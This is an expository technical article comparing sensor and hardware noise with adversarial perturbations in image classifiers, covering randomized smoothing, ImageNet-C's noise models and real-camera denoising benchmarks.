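An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as an electrical conductance and applies the inputs as voltages. Each current is the product of a voltage and a conductance, and the currents add up where the wires meet, so the chip computes a weighted sum in one step without moving the weights. But the conductances never exactly match the intended values, and they fluctuate.

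A basic noise model gives each weight an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation $\sigma_w$ and adds a readout error with standard deviation $\sigma_r$. For an input vector $x$, the variance of the computed sum is

$$\sigma_w^2\lVert x\rVert^2+\sigma_r^2.$$

With 1,000 inputs of size 1, a largest weight of 1 and an assumed weight error of 0.02, the first term gives the sum a standard deviation of 0.63. Rounding the weights to 8 bits would give 0.07. The analog noise changes with every reading if it comes from fluctuations, but stays the same if the chip stored the wrong conductance.

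Correlated errors can add up to a much larger total than independent ones. If temperature shifts all 1,000 weights by the same 0.02, the sum is off by 20 instead of 0.63. This is one way systematic errors can outweigh random noise, as they did in *Beyond Noise*, the temperature study of an analog accelerator. A simulation with only independent Gaussian noise would miss such errors.

Optical computers represent numbers by the intensity of light and have shot noise at the detector, as cameras do. The relative error depends on the total number of photons detected for a sum, so a sum of 1,000 products needs only 10 photons per multiplication to reach 10,000 photons and an error of 1%.

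Negative weights make this harder, because light intensity cannot be negative. One solution is to measure the positive and negative parts separately and subtract. If the two parts are 10,000 and 9,000 photons, the difference is 1,000, but the variances add to 19,000, so the standard deviation is 138, or 14% of the difference.

Training with simulated device noise replaces the ordinary loss $L(w)$ with its average over random weight errors $\varepsilon$. For small independent errors with variance $\sigma_w^2$,

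$$\mathbb{E}[L(w+\varepsilon)]\approx L(w)+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\sum_i\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i^2}.$$

The extra term is large where the loss curves steeply upwards, so training favours weights that can change slightly without much harm. Stutz and colleagues found that digital networks that tolerated bit flips also tolerated small changes to all the weights at once, which are closer to the errors analog hardware produces. Their failed attempt to train on one chip's fault pattern suggests a similar risk for analog chips, because a network tuned to one device at one temperature may do worse on another device or at a higher temperature.

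## How real noise differs from adversarial perturbations

Sensor noise and adversarial perturbations can both change every pixel by an amount too small to see, but at the same strength, noise does much less harm. Noise isn't selected to change the model's score, so most of its effects on the score cancel. An adversarial perturbation is selected so that its effects add up, which makes its total effect several hundred times larger for a typical classifier input.

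### Properties compared

| Property | Sensor noise | Adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the model | None | Selected for its effect on a model |
| Size limit | None, though very large errors are rare | Fixed in advance |
| Mean | Near zero, except in very dark or clipped areas | Any value within the limit |
| Dependence on brightness | Variance rises with brightness in raw images | Follows the model's sensitivity, not the light |
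| Correlation | Mostly short-ranged, plus shared row offsets | Coordinated across the whole image |
| Change between frames | Random part changes, fixed pattern stays | Can be identical in every frame |

Camera noise does not depend on which network will process the image. An adversarial perturbation that misleads one network may have no effect on another, although some also mislead other networks.

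The size limit on an adversarial perturbation usually applies to either the largest change in any single value or the perturbation's Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Noise has no such limit, but in an image with many pixels its Euclidean length hardly varies from one sample to the next, so it is easy to compare with the length of an adversarial perturbation.

The pixel changes in an adversarial perturbation are coordinated in that each one moves the model's score in the same direction. Changes to neighbouring pixels need not be correlated, so one pixel may get brighter and the next darker, with no visible pattern.

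### What averaging frames removes

Suppose a camera photographs a still scene $N$ times. Each frame contains the true value $x$, a fixed sensor error $b$, a fixed perturbation $\delta$, and fresh independent noise $\varepsilon_i$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of the frames is

$$x+b+\delta+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\varepsilon_i.$$

Averaging $N$ frames reduces the standard deviation of the random noise from $\sigma$ to $\sigma/\sqrt N$. Sixteen frames reduce noise of 8 units to 2, but leave a perturbation of 1 unit and the fixed sensor error unchanged. Averaging can even make the perturbation more reliable, because less noise remains that might cancel its effect on the score by chance.

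Averaging frames would not necessarily defend against adversarial perturbations, even if the attacker chose a new one for each frame. If the classifier is linear and each perturbation lowers the score by more than the margin, their average does too. Random errors cancel because they have different signs, but these perturbations all lower the score.

### Why random noise usually misses the decision boundary

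For a linear classifier with two classes, the decision boundary is a flat surface. An image with margin $c$ lies at a distance $r=c/\lVert u\rVert$ from it, where $u$ is the weight vector. The shortest perturbation that changes the label has length $r$ and is perpendicular to the boundary.

Now add independent Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of the image's $d$ colour values. By the margin formula given earlier, the label changes with probability

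$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{c}{\sigma\lVert u\rVert}\right)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

The number of values $d$ does not appear in this probability, but it does determine the length of the noise. The expected squared length is the sum of $d$ variances,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2=d\sigma^2,$$

so the noise has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt d$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and $\sqrt d$ is about 388. The actual length varies around $388\sigma$ by only about $0.7\sigma$.

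When $\sigma=r/5$, the noise is about 78 times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation, yet it changes the label in only 3 out of 10 million cases. When $\sigma=r$, the noise is 388 times as long, and 84% of the noisy copies keep their label.

Only one direction out of 150,528 leads straight to the boundary, and random noise has very little of its length in any one direction. Suppose all the weights have the same magnitude and every colour value changes by one unit. The total effect is 150,528 times that of a single change if each change lowers the score, but typically about 388 times if the signs are random.

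### Curved boundaries

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) drew this distinction between random and adversarial robustness in theory, using linear and quadratic classifiers as examples. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the $\sqrt d$ result to classifiers with curved boundaries, such as deep networks.

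At each point on the boundary between two classes, they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side of it. They define the curvature $\kappa$ as 1 divided by the radius of the smallest of these balls, so a flat boundary has zero curvature.

A rough calculation shows how flat the boundary must be. Along a random direction, an image typically has to move about $r\sqrt d$ before it reaches a flat boundary, and almost all of that movement is sideways. Over a sideways distance $s$, a curved boundary departs from a flat one by about

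$$\frac{\kappa s^2}{2}=\frac{\kappa r^2 d}{2}.$$

This is negligible only if it is much smaller than $r$, which requires $\kappa r$ to be much smaller than $2/d$. The theorem assumes a similar upper limit on $\kappa r$, which is at most $0.2/d$. For a 224-by-224 image, the smallest ball must then have a radius at least 750,000 times the distance $r$. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the $\sqrt d$ result may still hold without it.

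Even then, $\sqrt d$ is only a typical factor, because a single random direction can run nearly parallel to the boundary, and the image would have to move much further in that direction to cross the boundary.

Fawzi and colleagues also studied a case between random and adversarial. They chose $m$ directions at random and looked for the shortest label-changing perturbation that combines only those. Its length is about $r\sqrt{d/m}$, where $r$ is the length of the shortest label-changing perturbation overall and $d$ is the input dimension. When $m$ is 1% of $d$, this is only about ten times $r$. A perturbation restricted to randomly chosen directions can therefore still do far more harm than random noise.

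The paper tested this prediction on small networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and on two larger ImageNet networks, with 1,000 images each. On average, the measured length was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted length. Two-dimensional slices through the boundaries also looked nearly flat, except where the boundaries of several classes met. But the smallest set of directions tested contained 1% of the total, or about 1,500 for a 224-by-224 image, so the averages do not cover a single random direction, which is the case closest to noise.

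Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, added several kinds of random noise to 200 ImageNet pictures and measured how strong the noise had to be for VGG-19, a convolutional network, to change its label in 1.5% of cases. They predicted the results closely using only each picture's distance to the decision boundary and a constant they had fitted on a simple linear classifier.

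The same formula predicts how coarsely software can round the pixel values. If a worst-case change of at most 0.1 units per value can mislead VGG-19, the network should tolerate rounding in steps of about 32 units, which leaves eight brightness levels, or 3 bits per value. In a test on 8,000 images, most kept their label at about this coarseness. The test used dithering, which scatters the rounding errors to make them more like random noise.

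### From errors under noise to nearby adversarial errors

The relation between distance and error rate also works in reverse. If noise causes errors at a rate $\mu=\Phi(-r/\sigma)$, then a flat boundary lies at a distance of

$$r=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this relation to argue that adversarial errors are no surprise, given how often classifiers fail on noisy images.

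Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies of an image at $\sigma=0.1$, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33, the boundary lies 0.23 from the clean image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy lies about 5.54 away, or 24 times as far as the nearest error.

Reducing the error rate moves the boundary very little. Making random failures 10,000 times rarer, down to one in a million, only doubles the length of perturbation the classifier withstands, to 0.48.

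To compare real networks with this prediction, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which 1% of the noisy copies were misclassified for each test image. They then searched for the misclassified image nearest to the clean one. They tested several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, including some trained with added noise and one CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial perturbations. Most images lay close to the line predicted for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, with errors further away than predicted. A search can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter than the measured ones.

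With noise of $\sigma=0.08$, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". If the decision boundary were flat, the nearest poodle error would be about 0.25 from the original photograph, and a search found one at 0.19, roughly as predicted. But a search that allowed any wrong class found an error at 0.024, labelled "indri". The error rate for one wrong class is therefore a poor guide to the distance to another.

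These measurements show a pattern but don't prove that it must hold. For noisy images, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality proves that if a classifier errs on a fraction $\mu$ of the noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. This holds for any shape of decision boundary, because for a given error rate, a flat boundary keeps the noisy copies as far from the errors as possible. With 1% errors at $\sigma=0.1$, at least half of the noisy copies have an error within 0.23.

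Ford and colleagues tested five networks with 1,000 noisy copies of each image, and all five came close to this limit. Networks this close to it cannot become much more robust around noisy images unless they also make fewer errors on them.

The theorem does not cover the clean image, so a classifier could be correct everywhere near that image and make all its errors further out, where the noisy copies are. One network for handwritten digits behaved roughly like this after adversarial training, which made it robust to small perturbations without improving its accuracy under noise.

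Ford and colleagues suggest using noise to check claimed defences. Several published defences for ImageNet networks had only made adversarial errors harder to find with standard searches, and none of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. The digit network shows that such a check can also miss a real improvement.

### Why sensor noise weakens the argument

The argument assumes independent Gaussian noise of equal strength in every colour value. Sensor noise does not meet this assumption, especially after camera processing. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the noise, which contains every variance and correlation, and let $n$ be the direction straight towards a flat boundary. The error rate is then

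$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{\sqrt{n^{\mathsf T}\Sigma n}}\right).$$

The square root is the standard deviation of the noise in the direction $n$. With independent noise of equal strength, it is $\sigma$ in every direction, so the error rate is enough to find $r$. With correlated noise, finding $r$ also requires the direction of the boundary.

Suppose a camera's smoothing leaves noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in fine patterns and 0.3 in broad ones, and the classifier misclassifies 1% of the pictures. The decision boundary is then at a distance of 0.05 if only a fine pattern separates the classes, or 0.70 if only a broad one does, so the same error rate is compatible with distances that differ by a factor of 15.

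Correlated noise can also remove the factor of 388. If the noise is a single offset shared by the whole image, and the classifier's weights measure overall brightness, the noise has the same direction as the shortest adversarial perturbation. If the weights add up to zero, the same offset has no effect. Franceschi and colleagues show that for a weight vector with a random direction, the factor is still typically about $\sqrt d$ under correlated noise. Training does not choose weights at random, so this result is only a guide for trained classifiers.

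Franceschi and colleagues also tested noise that depends on brightness. They added noise only to nearly white pixels, with a variance proportional to the pixel's value, and kept the total amount equal for all images. With VGG-19 and 30,000 ImageNet images, the tolerated noise mostly fell within the predicted range of 0.5 to 2 times $r\sqrt d$. It sometimes exceeded the upper limit for images with many white pixels, meaning the network was more robust on those images than predicted. They suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, which matters less for the label.

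This noise resembles shot noise in only one respect. Real shot noise affects every pixel the light reaches, and its total amount varies with the scene. The experiment therefore supports the $\sqrt d$ result for one kind of unequal noise but does not test it on real camera noise.

An unintended experiment by Ford and colleagues shows how much the pattern of the noise can matter. They tested an ImageNet network trained with Gaussian noise on the highest level of Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. When they added the noise just before classification, the network classified 57% of the images correctly. Its accuracy was only 10% on the published files, which contain the same kind of noise but have gone through JPEG compression. The two versions look almost the same to a person, but compression rounds the noise into patterns that cover whole blocks of pixels, which the network had not seen in training.

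A black-level error or a fixed pattern violates the assumption that noise has zero mean. It shifts the image by the same amount every time, which can bring the image closer to the decision boundary before any random noise is added. In that case, it acts like a fixed perturbation that no adversary chose. Heavy tails are less of a problem for this argument because the score sums contributions from many pixels, so its error is nearly Gaussian unless a few pixels dominate it.

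### Randomized smoothing

Gaussian noise can also protect a classifier against adversarial perturbations. Randomized smoothing adds fresh noise to each of many copies of an image, runs a network on all of them, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how large a perturbation this procedure is guaranteed to withstand.

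Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives the most common label to a noisy copy, and suppose $p$ is above one half. An adversary shifts the image by $\delta$, which shifts the centre of the noisy copies too. Of all classifiers with the same $p$, the one that loses the most from this shift has a flat boundary at right angles to it. For that classifier, the probability falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right).$$

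The most common label stays the same as long as this value is above one half, which means

$$\lVert\delta\rVert<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius. If 99% of the copies get the same label at $\sigma=0.25$, the radius is 0.58. When there are several classes and the probability $p_B$ of the second most common label is known, the radius is $\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$. No method can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

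This formula is the same as in the previous argument, but the distance it gives has a different meaning. With a 1% error rate at $\sigma=0.1$, that distance is 0.23 in both cases. Ford and colleagues show that an ordinary classifier with a flat boundary makes an error at this distance, whereas Cohen and colleagues guarantee that a smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within it. The guarantee applies only to the majority answer, so the underlying network can still err on a much smaller perturbation.

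The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet images. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with at least the stated radius.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy without perturbation (%) | Radius | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 0.5 | 49 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 1.0 | 37 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 2.0 | 19 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 3.0 | 12 |

A radius of 0.5 corresponds to changing a single value by 127 units on the scale of 0 to 255, or every value by a third of a unit. Stronger noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture, so fewer images get the right label. The network also has to learn from noisy images at the same $\sigma$, because an ordinary network would misclassify too many of the noisy copies.

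Each certificate took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds, and had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The number of copies limits the radius because, even if all 100,000 agree, the program cannot exclude a small error rate and can certify only about $3.8\sigma$. At $\sigma=0.25$ that is 0.95, so certifying a radius of 1.0 needs stronger noise. Answering without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the program declined to answer for 12% of the images.

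This method uses noise as a tool and does not model a sensor. The designer chooses $\sigma$, which is the same for every pixel and image, whereas sensor noise depends on the light, the camera and the processing. The added noise is also far stronger, at 64 units per value for $\sigma=0.25$, compared with about 1 to 11 units in the earlier camera examples at low and high ISO.

A certificate may not cover ordinary sensor noise. Noise of 1.2 units per value in a 224-by-224 image has a length of about 466 units, or 1.8 on the scale of 0 to 1. This is more than three times the certified radius of 0.5, although shrinking the photograph may already have averaged most of the noise away. The smoothed classifier would very probably give the same answer anyway, because so little of the noise points towards the boundary. However, this is an average-case argument, and the certificate does not guarantee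 the result.

### Adversarial training and natural noise

If robustness to noise and robustness to adversarial perturbations are related, adversarial training should also help with noise. Ford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with the corruption types from ImageNet-C. The adversarially trained network did better than an ordinary one on noise, on blur and overall. Compared with training on added Gaussian noise, adversarial training helped more against blur and less against noise.

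Both methods made the networks worse on fog and low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, the ordinary network scored 85.7% and the adversarially trained one 55.3%. These 2019 results come from small images with artificial damage, so they do not establish what adversarial training would do for a current network with photographs from a noisy camera. Ford and colleagues could not test adversarial training on ImageNet because nobody had released a sufficiently robust network.

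Yan provides evidence from real camera noise, but for networks that remove noise rather than classify images. His method, hybrid adversarial training, starts with a clean picture $x$ and a copy $y$ with synthetic Gaussian noise. It then adds a small worst-case perturbation to $y$, which gives $y'$. The denoiser $f$ learns to minimize a loss proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\lVert f(y)-x\rVert^2+\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\lVert f(y)-f(y')\rVert^2.$$

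The first term rewards accurate denoising, and the second rewards similar results with and without the perturbation. Yan set $\alpha$ to 1, which weights them equally. If $\alpha$ were very large, the denoiser could satisfy the second term by producing the same picture for every input.

Yan also requires the perturbation to have a mean of zero. Adding a constant to every pixel makes a picture slightly brighter or darker but not noisy, so a denoiser need not remove the constant.

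He then tested the denoisers on PolyU, CC and SIDD, three collections of photographs with real noise. The table gives the PSNR in decibels. BM3D is an older method that does not use a neural network.

| Method | PolyU | CC | SIDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM3D | 37.40 | 35.19 | 25.65 |
| Synthetic noise only | 35.86 | 33.56 | 27.20 |
| Worst-case perturbed images only | 36.77 | 34.49 | 27.08 |
| Hybrid adversarial training | 37.82 | 36.26 | 33.44 |

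On SIDD, the hybrid method gained 6.2 decibels over ordinary training on synthetic noise, which means its mean squared error was about a quarter as large. Another denoiser, apparently trained on real noisy photographs, scored 33.50, almost the same. The gains on PolyU and CC were smaller, at 2.0 and 2.7 decibels.

The tradeoff was slightly worse performance on the noise that models are ordinarily trained to handle. On greyscale pictures with Gaussian noise of 15 units, the score fell from 31.68 to 31.36 decibels.

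Yan argues that training on worst-case perturbations around many noise levels prepares the denoiser for kinds of noise it has not seen. This is plausible for SIDD, whose noise is correlated between pixels, because the perturbations are not independent between pixels either. But exposure to the perturbations cannot be the whole explanation, because the denoiser trained only on perturbed images did no better on SIDD than the one trained on ordinary synthetic noise. The gain seems to depend on combining accurate denoising with the requirement that similar inputs give similar results.

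## How benchmark noise differs from noise measured in cameras

ImageNet-C is the usual test of a classifier's robustness to noise, but its noise comes from three short formulas applied to stored photographs. This noise is much stronger than the noise in most photographs and has a different pattern. The harm such differences cause is best known from denoising, where researchers have developed methods on artificial noise and then tested them on noise from real cameras.

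### ImageNet-C's three kinds of noise

Hendrycks and Dietterich say that Gaussian noise can appear in low light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise can result from bit errors. Their released code contains the exact settings. YAMLE, a machine-learning library, reproduces this code with a few changes that do not affect the noise on ImageNet-sized images.

Let $x$ be one colour value of a pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The function clip sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The Gaussian noise is

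$$x'=\mathrm{clip}(x+\sigma z),\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,1),$$

and the shot noise is

$$x'=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{n}{c}\right),\qquad n\sim\mathrm{Poisson}(cx).$$

Impulse noise replaces each colour value with probability $p$, with 0 or 1 equally likely as the replacement. In all three cases, every colour value of every pixel gets an independent random number.

| Severity | Gaussian $\sigma$ | $\sigma$ on the scale of 0 to 255 | Shot-noise scale $c$ | SNR of a white pixel with shot noise | Impulse share $p$ |
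|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 20 | 60 | 7.7 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 31 | 25 | 5.0 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 46 | 12 | 3.5 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.26 | 66 | 5 | 2.2 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 97 | 3 | 1.7 | 27% |

The count $n$ has variance $cx$, so $n/c$ has variance $x/c$, and a white pixel ($x=1$) has an SNR of $\sqrt c$ before clipping.

The highest severities destroy much of the picture. With $c=3$, a colour value can only be 0, 85, 170 or 255 on the usual scale. Clipping lowers every count above 3 to 3, so a white pixel becomes, on average, a light grey of about 198. The impulse noise acts on red, green and blue separately, so replacing 27% of the values alters 61% of the pixels.

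A severity level has no fixed physical meaning. The code uses a separate set of weaker values for images of 32 by 32 pixels, where the strongest Gaussian noise has a $\sigma$ of 0.10, between severities 1 and 2 for ImageNet. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), the first version of the paper, also warns that results on such small images do not predict results on larger ones.

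The test by Ford and colleagues showed that the published JPEG files can give very different results from noise added just before classification. The project's instructions, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, strongly recommend testing on these files rather than on noise computed in memory, so that everyone uses the same images.

### The same noise in electrons

The scale $c$ has a direct counterpart in a camera. If a white pixel collects $n_w$ electrons on average, a pixel of brightness $x$ collects $n_w x$, with a variance of $n_w x$. Dividing the count by $n_w$, so that white equals 1, gives a variance of

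$$\frac{n_w x}{n_w^2}=\frac{x}{n_w}.$$

This is the benchmark's formula with $n_w$ in place of $c$. Taken at face value, ImageNet-C's shot noise is therefore that of a sensor whose white pixels collect 60 electrons at severity 1 and 3 at severity 5.

Plötz and Roth (2017) measured the noise of four cameras in *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs*. For the Sony A7R, which has a large full-frame sensor, the part of the variance that rises with brightness $x$ was about $0.00002\,x$ at the lowest ISO setting. That implies about 50,000 electrons and an SNR of 224 at white.

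Raising the ISO 64-fold, from 100 to 6,400, cuts the number of electrons at white to 1/64, or about 780, and the SNR to 28. At ISO 25,600, the top of the range Plötz and Roth used, the SNR is still about 14, nearly twice that of severity 1. A phone's pixels are much smaller. If a phone pixel collects 5,000 electrons at white, a figure assumed for illustration, its SNR is 71 at the lowest ISO and about 9 after a 64-fold increase, which is close to severity 1.

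These figures understate how strong the benchmark's noise is. They describe raw values, whereas ImageNet-C adds its noise after the camera has applied a tone curve. With the approximate curve $f(x)=x^{1/2.2}$, the slope rule gives a relative error of

$$\frac{f'(x)\,\varepsilon}{f(x)}=\frac{1}{2.2}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{x},$$

so the finished picture has 2.2 times the SNR of the raw image. An SNR of 7.7 in the finished picture therefore requires only 3.5 in the raw image, or 12 electrons at white instead of 60. For severity 5 the calculation gives 0.6 electrons, though the slope rule is only rough when the noise is that strong.

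ImageNet-C also adds its noise after shrinking the picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so the shrinking does not average any of the noise away. A photograph with an SNR of 7.7 after a tenfold reduction in height and width had an SNR of only 0.77 at full size if its noise was independent between pixels, or about 1.8 if the noise was as correlated as in the earlier example based on SIDD phone pictures. This correction does not apply to a network that works at full resolution, as many detectors do to find distant objects.

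The Darmstadt Noise Dataset, which Plötz and Roth built from photographs taken with their four cameras, provides a direct measurement that avoids these conversions. Its raw images have an average PSNR of 39.4 decibels, equivalent to noise of 2.7 units on the scale of 0 to 255. After a simulated conversion to sRGB without denoising, the average is 30.0 decibels, or about 8 units. ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise ranges from 20 to 97 units.

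Denoising research had a milder form of the same problem. Plötz and Roth note that most methods had been tested on Gaussian noise of at least 10 units, which they believe was mostly an unquestioned habit.

Noise as strong as the benchmark's does occur in near-darkness, but an ordinary evening photograph has far less. The hardest pictures in the low-light dataset of *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* combine ISO 3,200 with 1/200 of the normal exposure, equivalent to ISO 640,000. At that setting, a pixel like the Sony A7R's would collect about 8 electrons at white. With the tone curve taken into account, this noise level is between the benchmark's severities 1 and 2.

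### Differences in pattern

Even at the right strength, the benchmark's noise would differ from a camera's in most other respects.

| Property | ImageNet-C | Raw image | Finished photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on brightness | None for Gaussian noise; shot noise vanishes in black areas | Variance rises linearly | Often strongest in shadows |
| Extreme values | Too rare in Gaussian noise, far too common in impulse noise | More frequent than in a Gaussian, by an amount that varies between cameras | Partly removed by the camera's denoising |
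| Correlation | None until JPEG compression | Little, apart from rows | Between neighbouring pixels and between colours |
| Row patterns | None | Visible in very low light | Can remain as faint stripes |
| Average error before clipping | Zero for Gaussian and shot noise; impulse noise brightens dark areas and darkens bright ones | Can be nonzero in very low light | Can appear as a colour cast |
| Clipping | Frequent, because the noise is so strong | At saturation, and at zero if the black level is too low | Mainly in deep shadows and highlights |

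The "shot noise" in ImageNet-C doesn't vary with brightness the way shot noise does in a finished photograph. In ImageNet-C, a dark tone of 0.1 gets one third as much shot noise as a bright tone of 0.9. In a real photograph, the tone curve amplifies the noise in dark areas, so the dark tone would have about 25% more noise than the bright one even without read noise. ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, which has the same strength at every brightness, is therefore closer to processed shot noise than the benchmark's own "shot noise" is.

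Clipping shifts average brightness much more in the benchmark's images than in a camera's. At severity 5, Gaussian noise turns a black area dark grey, with an average value of about 39 units. A camera's noise is a few units, so the shift in deep shadows is small.

Impulse noise is also an extreme model of bit errors, since most single-bit flips change an 8-bit colour value by at most 16. Hot pixels look like isolated impulses, but they are rare and stay in the same place in every picture.

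Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C to test general robustness with a varied set of corruptions, not to simulate a camera. But they also describe these corruptions as frequently encountered in natural images, which is hard to defend for noise at the strengths the benchmark uses.

Kamann and Rother (2020), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, considered the benchmark's transformations unrealistic and added their own noise model. It works on linear colour values, as a sensor does, and adds one random component to the brightness and another to the colour. The model makes dark pixels noisier than bright ones.

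The tested networks label every pixel of a street scene. The score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the area the two cover together, averaged over classes. The table shows this score in percent, averaged over the three mildest severities. Xception-71 and ResNet-50 are each the main part of a larger segmentation network here.

| Network | Clean | Gaussian | Shot | Impulse | Intensity-dependent |
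|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception-71 | 78.6 | 14.9 | 19.4 | 10.8 | 50.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.6 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 30.9 |
| DilatedNet | 68.6 | 15.6 | 18.4 | 14.0 | 35.4 |
| GSCNN | 80.9 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 29.7 |

DilatedNet looks slightly more robust than Xception-71 with Gaussian noise, but scores 15 points lower with the intensity-dependent noise. The noise model could therefore change which network a developer picks.

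The comparison does not isolate the effect of the pattern, because two noise types at the same severity may contain different amounts of noise. Weaker noise could explain much of the higher scores. It could also explain some of the change in ranking. A network that scores 15 has practically stopped working, so differences between networks at that level mean little.

### What the mismatch costs a denoiser

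Denoising gives a cleaner measurement because its output can be compared with a reference image pixel by pixel. The Darmstadt dataset, built for this purpose, contains 50 scenes, each photographed once at a high ISO and once at the camera's lowest ISO with a correspondingly longer exposure. The low-ISO picture has little noise and serves as the reference.

Plötz and Roth ran eight denoising methods on 1,000 crops from these scenes and supplied each with the noise strength. The table gives the average PSNR in decibels for five of the methods. WNNM, NCSR and TNRD were published after BM3D and had outperformed it on artificial Gaussian noise. MLP is a neural network, and TNRD also learns its filters from examples.

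| Method | Raw values | Raw values, noise equalized | sRGB values |
|---|---|---|---|
| No denoising | 39.39 | – | 29.98 |
| BM3D (2007) | 46.63 | 47.14 | 34.61 |
| WNNM (2014) | 46.29 | 47.10 | 34.44 |
| NCSR (2013) | 42.86 | 47.06 | 33.81 |
| MLP (2012) | 42.70 | 45.70 | 34.14 |
| TNRD (2015) | 44.98 | 45.69 | 29.92 |

On these real photographs, BM3D beat all four newer methods in every column. Its lead over WNNM was small, at 0.04 decibels in the middle column, and another old method, K-SVD, scored highest on sRGB values, at 36.55. It is therefore safer to conclude only that the newer methods had lost their advantage. The two learned methods did particularly badly on raw values, which suggests that they had adapted to the artificial noise in their training data.

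The middle column isolates the effect of brightness dependence. For these results, Plötz and Roth first applied a transformation that makes the noise about equally strong at every brightness. For pure shot noise, $2\sqrt n$ does this. Its slope is $1/\sqrt n$ and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt n$, so by the slope rule the transformed noise has a standard deviation of about 1 at any brightness. This step alone improved NCSR by 4.2 decibels and MLP by 3.0.

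The last column gives the results of denoising after conversion to sRGB. TNRD scored slightly below the untreated pictures. BM3D scored 34.61, compared with 37.86 when it was applied to the raw image before conversion. Plötz and Roth attribute such losses to the correlation that processing creates between pixels and colours.

In *Generating Training Data for Denoising Real RGB Images via Camera Pipeline Simulation*, Jaroensri, Biscarrat and colleagues (2019) tested whether training data with the right noise correlation solves this problem. They trained the same neural network on three kinds of noise: Gaussian noise of uniform strength, Gaussian noise mixed with noise that depends on brightness, and noise passed through a simulated camera with demosaicing, denoising and JPEG compression. They then tested it on JPEGs from three phones. The table gives the PSNR in decibels.

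| Phone | Untreated | Gaussian | Brightness-dependent | Simulated camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 8 | 32.4 | 32.3 | 32.6 | 35.2 |
| Pixel XL | 31.2 | 31.3 | 31.6 | 35.1 |
| Samsung Galaxy S7 | 41.1 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

The network trained on Gaussian noise removed artificial Gaussian noise well but left the photographs almost unchanged. Noise in phone photographs forms long grains instead of fine speckle, and the network apparently did not treat the grains as noise. Making the training noise depend on brightness helped by at most 0.4 decibels, so for these photographs the processing mattered far more than the dependence on brightness.

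The difference was larger still when Jaroensri and colleagues tested on raw photographs that had only been demosaiced. Training on the simulated camera's noise rather than Gaussian noise improved results by 7 to 9 decibels, reducing the mean squared error to between a fifth and an eighth of its value with Gaussian training.

Omitting demosaicing from the simulated training data reduced performance on the iPhone by 1.3 decibels, and omitting the camera's denoising reduced it by 0.5. In a separate comparison of demosaicing methods, simple bilinear interpolation gave 31.1 decibels, worse than the untreated photographs, while a method that follows edges gave 33.6. Simulations commonly use bilinear interpolation, although few consumer cameras do.

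### Which missing component matters most

In very low light, sensor effects matter even before any processing. Wei and colleagues trained the same network on a series of noise models, each adding one component to the last, and tested it on real raw photographs from a Sony camera. At a light factor of 300, the noisy picture has 1/300 of the reference's exposure, and software multiplies its values by 300.

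| Noise in the training data | PSNR at factor 100 | PSNR at factor 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian read noise only | 36.10 | 30.99 |
| Adding shot noise, approximated as Gaussian | 37.08 | 31.87 |
| Using true Poisson shot noise instead | 38.31 | 33.37 |
| Using heavy-tailed read noise instead | 39.10 | 35.69 |
| Adding row noise | 39.23 | 36.01 |
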